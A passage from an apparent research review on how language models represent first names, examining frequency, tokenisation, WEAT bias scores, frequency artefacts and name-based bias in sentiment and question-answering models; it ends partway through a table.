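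BERT and GPT-2 also have a frequency direction. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that a token's position along one direction of GPT-2's embedding table had a rank correlation of .78 with its frequency. The direction comes from a set of numbers that the model adds just before predicting the next word, and adding them makes common words more likely. When they removed these numbers from the smallest GPT-2, the measured distance between its predictions and the true word frequencies rose from .14 to .83. In the two largest versions it rose only from .14 to .17, so findings about rare words in small models may not carry over to large ones.

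This work applies most directly to names that have their own token, which are mostly the more common names. A name that the tokeniser splits has no single embedding whose distance from others can be measured, so the model has to build a representation of the name in its layers.

### How a model joins the pieces of a name

Researchers call the joining of a split word's tokens into one item detokenisation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the tokeniser had split into "Libert" and "arian". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that, in the early layers of two Llama models, the last token of a split word or of a full name such as "Neil Young" lost information about the individual tokens. The paper interprets this as a sign that the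 model had begun to treat the tokens as one item.

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that when a word was split into pieces, the whole word could usually be decoded from the vector of its last piece after three to five layers, though some words took up to 15. For 23 percent of split words, it could not be decoded at any layer. The 23 percent figure is for words in general, and the share for rare first names could be higher or lower.

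Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, examined the mechanism in twelve models. They split words that are normally a single token and compared the vector of the last piece in a late layer with the vector of the intact word, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In Llama 2, the similarity was .91 when "poor" was split into "po" and "or", but .48 when "error" was split into "err" and "or". The model's top prediction for the next token was the same as for the intact word in 78 percent of cases among the best-matched fifth of splits, compared with 24 percent among the worst-matched fifth. When they split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft", apparently reading the final "d" as the start of a new word.

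Busigin and Pinter located the joining by copying internal values from a successful split into a failed one and measuring how much of the difference disappeared. In Llama 2, most of the joining happened in the second layer. Attention carried a weak signal from the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network combined it with the last piece's own vector. Across all twelve models, the joining happened in the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers. A third piece added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one.

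Token count is therefore only a rough guide to how well a model represents a name. A model may represent one two-token name much better than another, depending on which tokens they contain. Researchers can't apply the method directly to most rare names, because it requires a single-token version of the name for comparison.

### One name in a thousand sentences

Wolfe and Caliskan measured how much a name's representation changes with context. They collected 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "Taylor", leaving out those about public figures such as Taylor Swift, and replaced "Taylor" with each of their 3,757 names in turn. Every name therefore appeared in the same sentences. For each name they calculated self-similarity:

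s(w) = [1 ÷ (n² − n)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)

In this formula, n is the number of sentences, and wᵢ is the name's vector in sentence i. Self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between the name's vectors over every pair of different sentences. If three sentences give pairwise similarities of .9, .8 and .7, self-similarity is .8. A name with the same vector in every sentence would score 1.

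They also used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how far each name's later vectors had moved from its initial ones. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA for comparing layers and networks. CKA finds which sentences have similar vectors in the early set, does the same for the late set, and scores how well the two patterns agree. A score of 1 means that the patterns match, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

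The table shows how the two measures correlate with name frequency. The "meaning" layer is the one whose embeddings best matched human ratings of how pleasant words are. In T5, this is also the output layer.

| Measure | Layer | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-similarity | First | −.688 | −.703 | −.523 | −.763 |
| | Second | −.683 | −.681 | −.574 | −.732 |
| | Meaning | −.693 | −.633 | −.573 | −.698 |
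| | Output | −.598 | −.640 | −.573 | −.649 |
| CKA with initial embedding | First | .461 | −.299 | .174 | .623 |
| | Second | .592 | .487 | .382 | .636 |
| | Meaning | .702 | .465 | .513 | .677 |
| | Output | .480 | .242 | .513 | .338 |

In every model and layer, the representations of rarer names varied less from one sentence to another. They were also less similar to the names' initial embeddings, except in the first layer of GPT-2. These correlations with name frequency are strong, but the underlying differences can be small. In BERT's first layer, for example, average self-similarity across sentences was .901 for single-token names and .923 for names split into several tokens.

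Rare names' representations change from their initial embeddings, yet end up much the same whatever the sentence. From these two results, Wolfe and Caliskan infer overfitting, meaning that the model has learned a few examples too closely to generalise from them. They conclude that the model moves each rare name's representation towards the few contexts in which the name appeared during training. If the representation barely changed from its initial embedding and also varied little with context, they would call it underfit, because the model would be relying on a general-purpose vector.

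### Other explanations for the same pattern

Part of the pattern could come from splitting rather than from a lack of examples. For split names, Wolfe and Caliskan joined the vectors of the pieces end to end. The cosine similarity of two joined vectors is roughly the average of the similarities of their pieces, so joining does not itself raise self-similarity. But each piece of a split name always has the same neighbour. In all 1,000 sentences "isha" comes directly after "Lat", whereas the neighbours of "Nancy" change every time. Busigin and Pinter found that in Llama 2 the signal from a preceding piece of the same word mattered about eight times as much as that from a preceding separate word. The vector for a split name should therefore vary less between sentences, even if the name appears many times in the training data.

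The published correlations allow an estimate of how much splitting could explain. If frequency affected self-similarity only through whether a name is split, the correlation between frequency and self-similarity would equal the correlation between frequency and splitting multiplied by the correlation between splitting and self-similarity. Wolfe and Caliskan report the size of the correlation between frequency and splitting, and the formula given earlier for yes-or-no properties sets a maximum for the correlation between splitting and self-similarity. The product can be at most about .71 in BERT, .66 in XLNet, .63 in GPT-2 and .43 in T5.

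BERT's correlations, which reach .69, fall within that limit, so splitting alone could in principle explain them. T5's, at .52 to .57, are well above it, and so are XLNet's in the early layers. Something else related to frequency must contribute to the correlations in those models. It could be a lack of training examples or the number of pieces, since the rarest names tend to have the most. Correlations among single-token names alone would help to distinguish these explanations, but Wolfe and Caliskan report only the averages for single-token and split names.

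In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) studied BERT using only the vector of each word's first piece, so combining the vectors of several pieces cannot have affected their results. They put 500 words into the same 30 sentences and trained a classifier to identify the sentence from the word's vector. The classifier was wrong 4.5 percent of the time for words with fewer than 1,000 occurrences in the training text, and less than 0.07 percent of the time for words with more than 100,000. The vectors of rare words therefore contained less information about the sentence. However, BERT's vocabulary includes only words with more than about 10,000 occurrences, so the rare words were all split and the common ones were mostly whole. Splitting could still have affected the results, because BERT reads in both directions and the first piece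 of a split word is always followed by the same second piece.

Their results for country names are more helpful. In identical sentences, the vectors for African, Oceanian, Central American and Caribbean country names occupied a region with a radius 10 to 15 percent smaller than that for North American names. Many of these names are probably common enough to be single tokens in BERT, in which case the difference is due more to how often the names appear than to their being split into several tokens.

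A common name's low self-similarity may also be partly due to its variety of uses. "Jordan" can be a man, a woman, a country or a surname, and a model should represent each differently. Zhou and colleagues found that words with more than ten dictionary senses were much harder to identify from their vectors than words with only one. High self-similarity may be appropriate for a rare name if it has only one use.

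The CKA results are harder to interpret than the self-similarity results. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) showed that ordinary CKA rises with the length of the vectors, even when the data are random. A BERT vector has 768 numbers, and two joined vectors have 1,536. For 1,000 sentences of random numbers, the approximation that Murphy and colleagues cite gives about .43 for the single vectors and .61 for the joined ones. Real embeddings are far from random, so the distortion is probably smaller for them. This distortion would raise the scores of split names, but Wolfe and Caliskan found lower scores for them in nearly every layer, so it cannot have produced their result.

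A more serious difficulty is that Kornblith and colleagues define CKA on data with the average subtracted. A name's row in the embedding table is the same in all 1,000 sentences, so the subtraction removes it completely. In BERT and GPT-2, what remains is mainly the name's position in the sentence, because these models add a position vector at the start. If Wolfe and Caliskan followed that definition, a low score may show that later layers keep less information about position, rather than that they have moved away from the name's original embedding. T5 and XLNet do not add a position vector, so it is unclear what varied in their initial embeddings.

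GPT-2's scores are also close to zero throughout. In the first layer, where the correlation is negative, single-token names averaged .020 and split names .026. In the meaning layer, the averages were .004 and .001. The correlations, both negative and positive, are weak evidence about rare names because hardly any name resembles its initial embedding by this measure.

The self-similarity result is well supported. The surrounding sentence had less influence on how these models represented rare names than on how they represented common ones. Overfitting is a plausible cause, but neither measure tests for it directly. A direct test would check whether a model's vectors for a rare name in new sentences resemble its vectors for that name in the sentences it was trained on.

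### Names with a famous bearer

A name that appears often in training text can cause a different problem when most of that text is about one person. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave eight models a first name and checked whether each continued with a well-known person's surname. They used people often in the US news in 2018 and, separately, historical figures.

Given only the first name, the largest GPT-2 produced the surname for 50.7 percent of the people in the news. The figure was 62.0 percent when the name followed "A new report from CNN says that" and still 21.1 percent when it followed "I want to introduce you to my best friend,". The original GPT, trained on fiction, did so for 0, 7.0 and 1.4 percent on the same three prompts. The largest GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8 percent after "Donald" alone and 34.1 percent after "Donald" in the best-friend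 prompt.

The strongest effects came from less popular names. Hillary ranked 788th in the 1990 US census and Bernie 757th, yet the model gave "Clinton" a probability of 80.9 percent after "Hillary" and "Sanders" 66.8 percent after "Bernie". Elizabeth ranked fifth, and its most likely continuation was a comma, at 4.7 percent. The effect seems to depend on how far one person dominates the mentions of a name. Most news stories containing "Hillary" are about the same woman, while Elizabeth has many well-known bearers. A model may therefore still associate a name with one particular person even if the name appears often in its training text.

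The association also affected longer texts. Shwartz and colleagues had each model write 50 continuations of "[name] is a" for each of the 100 most frequent male names, the 100 most frequent female names, and the names of people in the news. They removed the name from each text and trained classifiers to tell which of two names it had been written for. For the largest GPT-2, the average score was .549, where 1 is perfect, but the score was .966 for Bernie and .922 for Donald. Texts about Donald were also more negative, with an average negative-sentiment score of .546, compared with .331 for all names.

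Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 templates for reading questions about two people, filled each with two names of the same gender, and then swapped the names. A large RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, changed its answer in 9.8 percent of all swaps and in 34.6 percent of swaps involving the name Hillary. The same model trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles that uses names interchangeably, changed its answer in only 2.5 percent. They did not test very uncommon names, but say that effects on such names would disproportionately affect minority groups.

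### Demographic groups without labels

Embeddings also contain the group patterns that make a name a demographic proxy. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) took first names with at least 1,000 births in the Social Security data and removed those that mostly mean something else in text, such as May and Virginia. They then used a standard algorithm to sort the names' word2vec vectors into 12 groups by similarity. The algorithm had no information about gender, race or age, which they looked up only afterwards.

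| Examples from the group | Female | Average birth year | Largest racial or ethnic shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janice, Jeanette, Mattie | 98% | 1968 | White 84%, Black 8% |
| Kayla, Carsyn, Aislynn | 78% | 1993 | White 95%, Black 2% |
| Marquisha, Latisha, Takiyah | 89% | 1978 | Black 48%, White 47% |
| Dashaun, Jamell, Demetrius | 5% | 1984 | White 59%, Black 32% |
| Miguel, Violeta, Emilio | 56% | 1986 | Hispanic 70%, White 21% |
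| Kamal, Maryam, Rohan | 65% | 1991 | White 56%, Asian 32% |

Another group consisted largely of Israeli names such as Yael and Shai, a category that an American researcher might not have thought to test. The words closest to that group included "kosher" and "synagogues", so the vectors also reflected religion. No group of first names captured Asian Americans as a whole, possibly because many Asian Americans have first names that are common among other Americans. When Swinger and colleagues used surnames instead, one group did capture them.

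The grouping shows that text alone is enough to separate many names by gender, generation and ethnicity, but name frequency may account for some of the separation by ethnicity. Gong and colleagues found that word2vec places rare words near other rare words, and the ethnic groups in these data also differ in name frequency. These are also fixed vectors from an older method, and a current model's layers could strengthen such patterns or discard them.

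### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Researchers often look for a trait inside a model by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the trait from the model's internal vectors. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025), for example, put 470 first names into a fixed set of Wikipedia sentences and averaged each name's vectors. It then trained probes to predict the name's gender from either the whole averaged vector or a single number, the vector's position along an estimated gender direction. Strict selection by race and number of records left few gender-ambiguous names on the list, which makes the task easier than it would be for names in general.

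In *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024) probed name embeddings and found that gender was harder to detect in Asian names than in other names. When they asked models whether two characters were romantically involved, the models predicted romance less often for same-gender pairs and for pairs that included an Asian name. The lower rate for Asian names could reflect an association with race, but it could also arise because a model that cannot tell a name's gender may fail to recognise a pair as a man and a woman.

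That explanation assumes that the model uses the information the probe detects, which a probe alone can't show. A probe can learn any pattern that predicts its labels, including one that plays no part in the model's answer. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) reports an apparent case. Inside a small Llama 3.2 model, information about the gender of a sign-off name was in much the same place as information about wording more typical of women or men. Yet changing the name had no effect on the emails, job applications and resignation letters that a model wrote, while changing the wording made them shorter or less formal. The comparison is loose, because the written outputs appear to come from GPT-4 and the internal measurements from Llama. The outcomes were also features of style, and a name that doesn't affect style could still affect a hiring decision.

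To show that a model uses information it encodes internally, an experimenter has to change that information and see whether the output changes, as Busigin and Pinter did when they copied values from one split word into another. For first names, this would mean replacing only the part of Latisha's vector that indicates race and asking the model the same question again. Later work on reducing bias edits activations in this way. But race is hard to isolate from the other things the vector encodes, since a direction that separates Latisha from Nancy may also separate rare names from common ones.

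## Whether rare names are scored as more negative

Race is also hard to separate from rarity in the most widely used measure of how favourably a model represents a name. The measure adapts the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment in which people pair words from different categories as fast as they can. Psychologists take a faster response as a sign that a person links the two categories. In the original 1998 study, 26 participants found it much easier to pair pleasant words with European-American names than with African-American names.

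Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction times with similarities between word embeddings. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) gives a single word w this score:

s(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] ÷ standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all words x in A and B

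Here A is a set of pleasant words, B is a set of unpleasant words, and cos is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. Suppose a name has cosines of .30, .26 and .22 with "joy", "love" and "peace", and .20, .16 and .12 with "agony", "awful" and "failure". The two means, .26 and .16, differ by .10. The standard deviation of the six cosines is about .065, so the score is .10 ÷ .065, or about 1.5. A positive score means that the name is closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones.

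The score would not change if all six cosines were .05 lower, or if all were half as large. So a rare name doesn't score as unpleasant just because its embedding is far from every other word. Rarity lowers the score only if it reduces the name's similarity to pleasant words more than its similarity to unpleasant ones.

To compare two groups of names, Caliskan and colleagues used only the numerator of the formula for each name. They subtracted one group's average from the other's and divided by the standard deviation across all the names, which gives an effect size of at most 2. This effect size is relative, so a large one does not mean that a model represents the lower-scoring group as unpleasant. *ML-EAT* (2024) re-examined their comparison of young and old people's names, which had an effect size of 1.21 in favour of the young, and found that both sets were closer to the pleasant words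 than to the unpleasant ones.

### European-American and African-American names

Caliskan and colleagues tested GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Like word2vec, GloVe gives each word a fixed vector. The effect size was 1.41 in favour of European-American names when they used the names from the 1998 experiment. With the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, it was 1.50 using 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, and 1.28 using eight of each. Psychologists conventionally call .8 a large effect, but these figures are not comparable with those from human studies because the "subjects" here are words.

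The link to hiring depends on treating a name's closeness to pleasant words as the counterpart of an invitation to interview, an assumption that Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) stated in a draft of the paper.

Name frequency affected the test from the start. The 1998 list had 50 names per group, but 18 of the African-American names were too rare to have a vector in GloVe. Caliskan and colleagues dropped them and removed 18 European-American names at random to keep the groups the same size. They also repeated the tests with word2vec vectors from a smaller collection of news text. The effect size for the 1998 names fell from 1.41 to .58, and the difference between young and old people's names disappeared. They note that less common words, especially names, appear rarely in the smaller collection, which makes their vectors noisier.

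### Frequency and pleasantness within minority names

A comparison of two groups can't show whether a rarer name scores worse than a more common name from the same group. Wolfe and Caliskan came closer to answering that question when they calculated the single-word score for each name on their list and correlated it with name frequency. They put each name into the sentence "This person's name is …" and each pleasant or unpleasant word into "This is …". They took the vectors from the same "meaning" layer they used in their self-similarity test, and if a word was split into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors.

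The race test used minority names and the same lists of pleasant and unpleasant words as in 2017. The gender tests used female names and measured whether each name was closer to words for career or family, mathematics or the arts, and science or the arts. In the table, a positive correlation means more frequent names were closer to the first category in each pair.

| Test | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
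|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant or unpleasant, 25 words each | .492 | −.011 | .020 | −.139 |
| Pleasant or unpleasant, 8 words each | −.021 | −.022 | .229 | .020 |
| Career or family | −.553 | .065 | .063 | −.333 |
| Mathematics or arts | −.311 | .139 | .094 | −.199 |
| Science or arts | −.304 | .244 | −.080 | .164 |

The .492 correlation is the main evidence that models represent rare minority names as more unpleasant, but it comes from one model, BERT, and one word list. With the shorter list, BERT's correlation is −.021. The race correlations for GPT-2, T5 and XLNet range from −.139 to .229, and six of the eight race correlations in the table lie between −.14 and .02.

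If BERT represented rare minority names as generally unpleasant, a correlation should appear with both word lists, but it appears only with the longer one. That list includes concrete nouns such as "diploma", "vomit" and "prison", while the shorter one consists mostly of words for feelings and judgements, such as "happy" and "awful". T5 shows a correlation only with the shorter list. The results therefore seem to depend heavily on the words and model used.

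The .492 correlation also pools several groups. If Hispanic women's names, for example, were both rarer and less pleasant in BERT than Asian men's names, the pooled correlation would be positive even if frequency made no difference within either group. The calculation may also have included White names. Wolfe and Caliskan's list has 920 names labelled Asian, Black or Hispanic, and a correlation of .492 across 920 names gives a p-value of roughly 10⁻⁵⁷. They report 10⁻¹⁶⁷, which would take about 2,750 names. If White names were included, part of the correlation could be a difference between White names and the rest.

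The gender results show that more exposure to a name does not necessarily remove bias. In BERT, the more frequent a female name was, the more closely the model associated it with family rather than career, and with the arts rather than mathematics or science. XLNet had the same pattern for family and mathematics, but not for science. In GPT-2, more frequent female names were slightly closer to mathematics and science.

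A plausible explanation for BERT is that the model learns a female name's gender better when the name is common, and then associates the name with whatever the text associates with women. A rare female name might be stereotyped less because the model has barely learned its gender. If so, adding mentions of rare names to the training text would help only if the new mentions were less stereotyped than the old ones. Wolfe and Caliskan likewise say that increased representation needs fair and diverse contexts.

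### The objection that WEAT measures rarity

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, argue that a low score for a rare name may come from the measure itself. People use positive words more often than negative ones. Because embeddings tend to group words by frequency, a rare name could end up nearer to negative words just because those words are rarer too.

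If rarity lowers the invented name's three cosines with pleasant words by .04 and raises its three cosines with unpleasant words by .04, its score falls from about 1.5 to about .5, even though nobody has written anything worse about people with that name. Van Loon and colleagues cite Wolfe and Caliskan's correlation of .492 as consistent with their own argument. That correlation could arise because BERT learned worse associations for rare names, or because WEAT gives rare words lower scores.

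To test the idea, they used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas, mostly from 2010 to 2014. They trained a word2vec model on a sample from all the areas, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each area. They ran WEAT on each copy with the names and words from the 2017 study. A higher score meant more anti-Black bias. They repeated the procedure five times and averaged the results.

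They then compared the scores with five other measures for the same areas. Implicit bias is the average result of online Implicit Association Tests, and explicit bias is how much more warmly the same people said they felt towards European Americans than towards African Americans. Racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action come from surveys of White residents. Residential segregation is the proportion of one group that would have to move for the groups to be evenly spread across the area.

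The table gives standardised coefficients, which without controls are the same as correlations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Controlling for Black share of population | Controlling for relative frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | .23* | .22* | .12* | .06 |
| Explicit bias | .23* | .14* | .16* | .10 |
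| Racial resentment | −.19* | −.10* | −.09 | −.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −.23* | −.18* | −.12 | −.08 |
| Residential segregation | −.19* | −.12* | −.12 | −.12 |

The standard controls (poverty, population, density, education, the rural share of households and region) barely affected the link with implicit bias, which stayed at .22. Controlling for one other variable, the share of name mentions in the area's tweets that were distinctively Black names, reduced it to .06, and none of the five relationships remained significant.

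WEAT's anti-Black scores were also lower in areas with more racial resentment, more opposition to affirmative action and more segregation, which is hard to explain if WEAT measures prejudice. It makes more sense if WEAT was mainly measuring how rare Black names were. Black residents' share of the population accounted for more than half the variation in how often Black names appeared, so the scores would be highest where few Black people live, regardless of White residents' attitudes.

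### Whether the bias is entirely an artefact

The loss of significance does not establish that the anti-Black bias WEAT detected is "a complete methodological artifact", as Van Loon and colleagues call it. With 214 areas, each coefficient has a margin of error of about ±.13, so the .06 for implicit bias is compatible both with no relationship and with one almost as strong as the original .23. For segregation, the coefficient is −.12 with the standard controls and still −.12 after controlling for name frequency, though the estimate becomes less certain and is no longer significant. That is more than 60 percent of the original −.19.

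It is also unclear whether researchers should control for name frequency. How often people in an area write about Black people may depend on segregation and prejudice as well as on how many Black people live there. If White residents of a segregated city rarely mention anyone called Jamal, controlling for mentions of Jamal removes some of what the researchers wanted to measure.

The analysis also compares areas, so it could explain why WEAT finds more bias in one city than in another without explaining the average gap between Black and White names across all cities. A stronger test would compare Black and White names of equal frequency in the same text. Still, the results are good evidence against using WEAT to rank regions or groups of writers without measuring name frequency. The usual social and economic controls would not have revealed the problem.

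### Changing frequency without changing meaning

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of frequency by altering the training text. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, they scored ordinary words by their closeness to female words minus their closeness to male words. In embeddings of English Wikipedia, common words tended to score as male. They then shuffled Wikipedia's words at random and trained the embeddings again. Shuffling keeps each word's count but destroys its context, which removes any real association with men or women. Common words still scored as male.

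They suggest that the scores reflect the different frequencies of the male and female words. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in their text and "she" 3.5 million times. As an alternative, they counted how often a word appeared near each set of gendered words and took the logarithm of the ratio of the two rates. A word that makes up 2 in every 10,000 words near female terms and 1 in every 10,000 near male terms scores log 2, or about 0.69. This measure did not clearly depend on frequency, but it varied more for rare words, which would limit its use for the rarest names.

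Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, changed the frequency of one word at a time. They deleted sentences containing "he" until its count fell from about 12 million to 10,000, while the count of "she" hardly changed. In the resulting GloVe embeddings, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" as more male than "wrestler". They found similar distortions when comparing "African" with "European" and "rich" with "poor".

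In GloVe, frequent words moved towards the more frequent of the two comparison words, and rare words towards the rarer one. Van Loon and colleagues propose this mechanism for names. But in the version of word2vec that Valentini and colleagues tested, the distortion affected only very frequent words. Van Loon and colleagues used another version of word2vec and do not report how common their pleasant and unpleasant words were, so their explanation is plausible but not directly confirmed.

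GloVe is the method most prone to this distortion, and in the 2017 study it gave an effect size of 1.41 for names that scored .58 in word2vec. Some of the larger figure may come from name frequency, but the two sets of vectors were also trained on different texts.

Rarity can also make a score unstable without pushing it in a particular direction. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, developed a way to estimate how much each training document contributes to a WEAT result. They trained GloVe on 20 years of *New York Times* articles and measured whether science words were closer to male words than arts words were. Removing the most influential 0.07 percent of articles reversed the result. Many of the most influential articles contained "hers" or were about astronomy, because "hers" and "astronomy" were the rarest words in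 their word sets.

When Brunet and colleagues removed articles, rare words moved the most. The logarithm of word frequency accounted for about 83 percent of the variation in how far words moved. Wolfe and Caliskan cite this work as showing that rare words are the most biased, but the result concerns how easily a few documents can move a rare word. Those documents could make a rare name's score either more negative or more positive.

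### Sentiment scores for sentences with different names

Embedding tests measure similarities inside a model, which may not carry over to its output. Van Loon and colleagues cite earlier work in which bias scores from embeddings did not correlate with bias in the applications that used those embeddings. Sentiment classifiers allow a more direct test because they output a score for how positive or emotional a text is.

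In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) created the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 short English sentences. They wrote eleven templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]" and "I saw [person] in the market", and filled them with words and phrases for men and women and with 40 first names from the 2017 WEAT study, half African-American and half European-American.

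Fifty teams in a 2018 competition ran their systems on these sentences without knowing what they were for. The systems rated each sentence from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence (how positive it is). For each of 144 combinations of template and emotion word, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the average score for sentences with African-American names to the average for sentences with European-American names. The table shows how many submissions had a significant difference in each direction.

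| Score | Submissions | Higher for African-American names | Higher for European-American names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 46 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 46 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 45 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Valence | 36 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

The direction is consistent, but the differences are small. For the 29 submissions that gave higher valence to European-American names, where the African-American average was lower, the gap was about .011, or around 1 percent of the scale. A gap that small would rarely change the reading of one sentence, but it could matter in a system that ranks many people by score.

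By contrast, Kiritchenko and Mohammad's own baseline system, which used only the individual words in the competition's training tweets, scored sentences with African-American names as slightly more positive. The differences varied by less than .002. This suggests that many of the other systems picked up their negative associations from additional resources, such as pre-trained embeddings and emotion dictionaries, but the teams did not supply enough detail to confirm this. In a system like the baseline, a name so rare that it never appears in the training tweets has no effect on the score.

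Group averages also hide differences between individual names. Jasmine and Shaniqua are both on the African-American list, and their scores could differ a great deal without affecting the published result. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, measured this variation. They took 1,000 real comments from each of four online sources, replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures, and scored the edited comments with a sentiment model and a toxicity model.

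On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring names averaged .36 to .42 per comment, about a fifth of the scale. The standard deviation across names was .07 to .08. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the average gap was .10 to .12. For example, the toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at .90 and "I hate Rihanna" at .69.

These gaps are not comparable with the 1 percent difference between racial groups, because a gap between extremes grows as the researcher tries more names, while averaging 20 names cancels much of the variation between them. The names also belonged to people whom many writers had praised or attacked, so they carry far more meaning than ordinary first names. The result does show that a frequently mentioned name can still score as negative.

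Prabhakaran and colleagues also examined whether these changes would alter a moderation decision. For each name, they compared the comments that the model labelled toxic before and after the substitution, using the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (comments labelled toxic both times ÷ comments labelled toxic at least once)

The average distance was between .10 and .40, depending on the score at which a comment counted as toxic. The paper takes this to mean that roughly 10 to 40 percent of toxic comments could change label, which is probably somewhat high. If a model labels 100 comments toxic before the names are changed and 100 after, with 80 in common, the distance is 1 − 80 ÷ 120, or .33, but only 20 of the original 100 have lost the label. Names made the most difference in milder comments, which had less other evidence of toxicity.

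Both classifier studies tested systems from 2018 and 2019, so their figures may not hold for current models. Researchers still use the sentences, and the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes them as frequently used to test sentiment and toxicity classifiers. Neither study varied name frequency, but researchers could test its effect by adding rare White names, such as Aislynn, to the corpus and matching them with equally rare Black names. Aislynn should score lower than Nancy if rarity lowers the scores, and higher than an equally rare Black name if race does. Researchers have made such comparisons for question answering.

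## Experiments that separate rarity, token count and demographic group

Names typical of different demographic groups also tend to differ in frequency and token count, so group, frequency and token count could each contribute to a gap in a model's answers.

The group associated with a name can affect a model's output in at least four ways. The model may have learned associations from texts about people with the name. It may have had few examples of the name to learn from. The tokeniser may have split the name, which is more likely for rare names, and the model may combine the pieces badly. The name's spelling can also affect the output, even if the model has hardly seen the name, because a fragment such as "isha" occurs in other names from the same group.

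Current models seem to infer group membership from rare names. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compared language models with a standard statistical method that infers ethnicity from surname and place of residence. The language models outperformed this method in every band of surname frequency, though by a larger margin for common surnames. A rare name can therefore lead to both erratic and stereotyped answers.

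The raw gap is enough to show whether people with a group's typical names get worse answers. Explaining the gap requires names that differ in one property (rarity, token count or demographic group) and match on the others.

### Correlated predictors in a regression

The usual remedy is a regression that predicts the output from group, frequency and token count together. Each coefficient estimates the effect of one property with the others held constant, but the estimates become imprecise when the properties are closely related. For property j, the variance of the coefficient is

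Var(bⱼ) = σ² ÷ [(n − 1) × sⱼ² × (1 − Rⱼ²)]

σ² is the variance in the output that the regression leaves unexplained, n is the number of names, sⱼ² is the variance of the property across names, and Rⱼ² is the share of that variance that the other predictors explain. The last factor is 1 if they explain none of it and .2 if they explain 80 percent, which makes the variance of the estimated coefficient five times as large and its standard error about 2.2 times as large. A sample of 500 names is then as informative as 100 names with unrelated properties. An effect of 2 percentage points would be statistically significant with a standard error of .8, but not with one of 1.8.

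The other predictors could realistically explain 80 percent of the variance in token status. Wolfe and Caliskan report a rank correlation of .835 between a name's frequency and its being a single token in BERT. This implies that frequency alone explains about 70 percent of the variance, which multiplies the variance of the token-count coefficient by 3.3. Adding name length and group would raise the share. In practice, the regression can estimate the effect of token count only from names whose token count differs from what the other predictors suggest, and these names can be unusual in other ways, as "Song" is.

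Testing more names can make estimates more precise, but it can't correct for a badly measured control, such as one that counts people with a name instead of mentions of the name in text.

### Common and rare names on Social IQa

Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023), in *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, compared the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent names in 139 years of US birth records. They turned Social IQa questions into templates with gaps for a name and its pronouns, then filled the gaps using each name. They tested GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, each with a new layer added to select one of a question's three answers, after fine-tuning the models on Social IQa for ten epochs.

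After fine-tuning, the error rates for common and rare names differed by less than 1 percent in relative terms, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Jeoung and colleagues also measured how consistently a model answered the same question for different names:

agreement = Σⱼ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) ÷ [N(N − 1)]

N is the number of names, and nⱼ is the number for which the model chose answer j. The agreement score is the probability that two names drawn at random receive the same answer. If 190 of 200 names receive one answer, 8 another and 2 the third, the score is (190 × 189 + 8 × 7 + 2 × 1) ÷ (200 × 199), or .904. A split of 180, 15 and 5 gives .815.

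The table shows the relative differences in agreement after fine-tuning. A positive number in the first three rows means that common names had higher agreement, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Comparison | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
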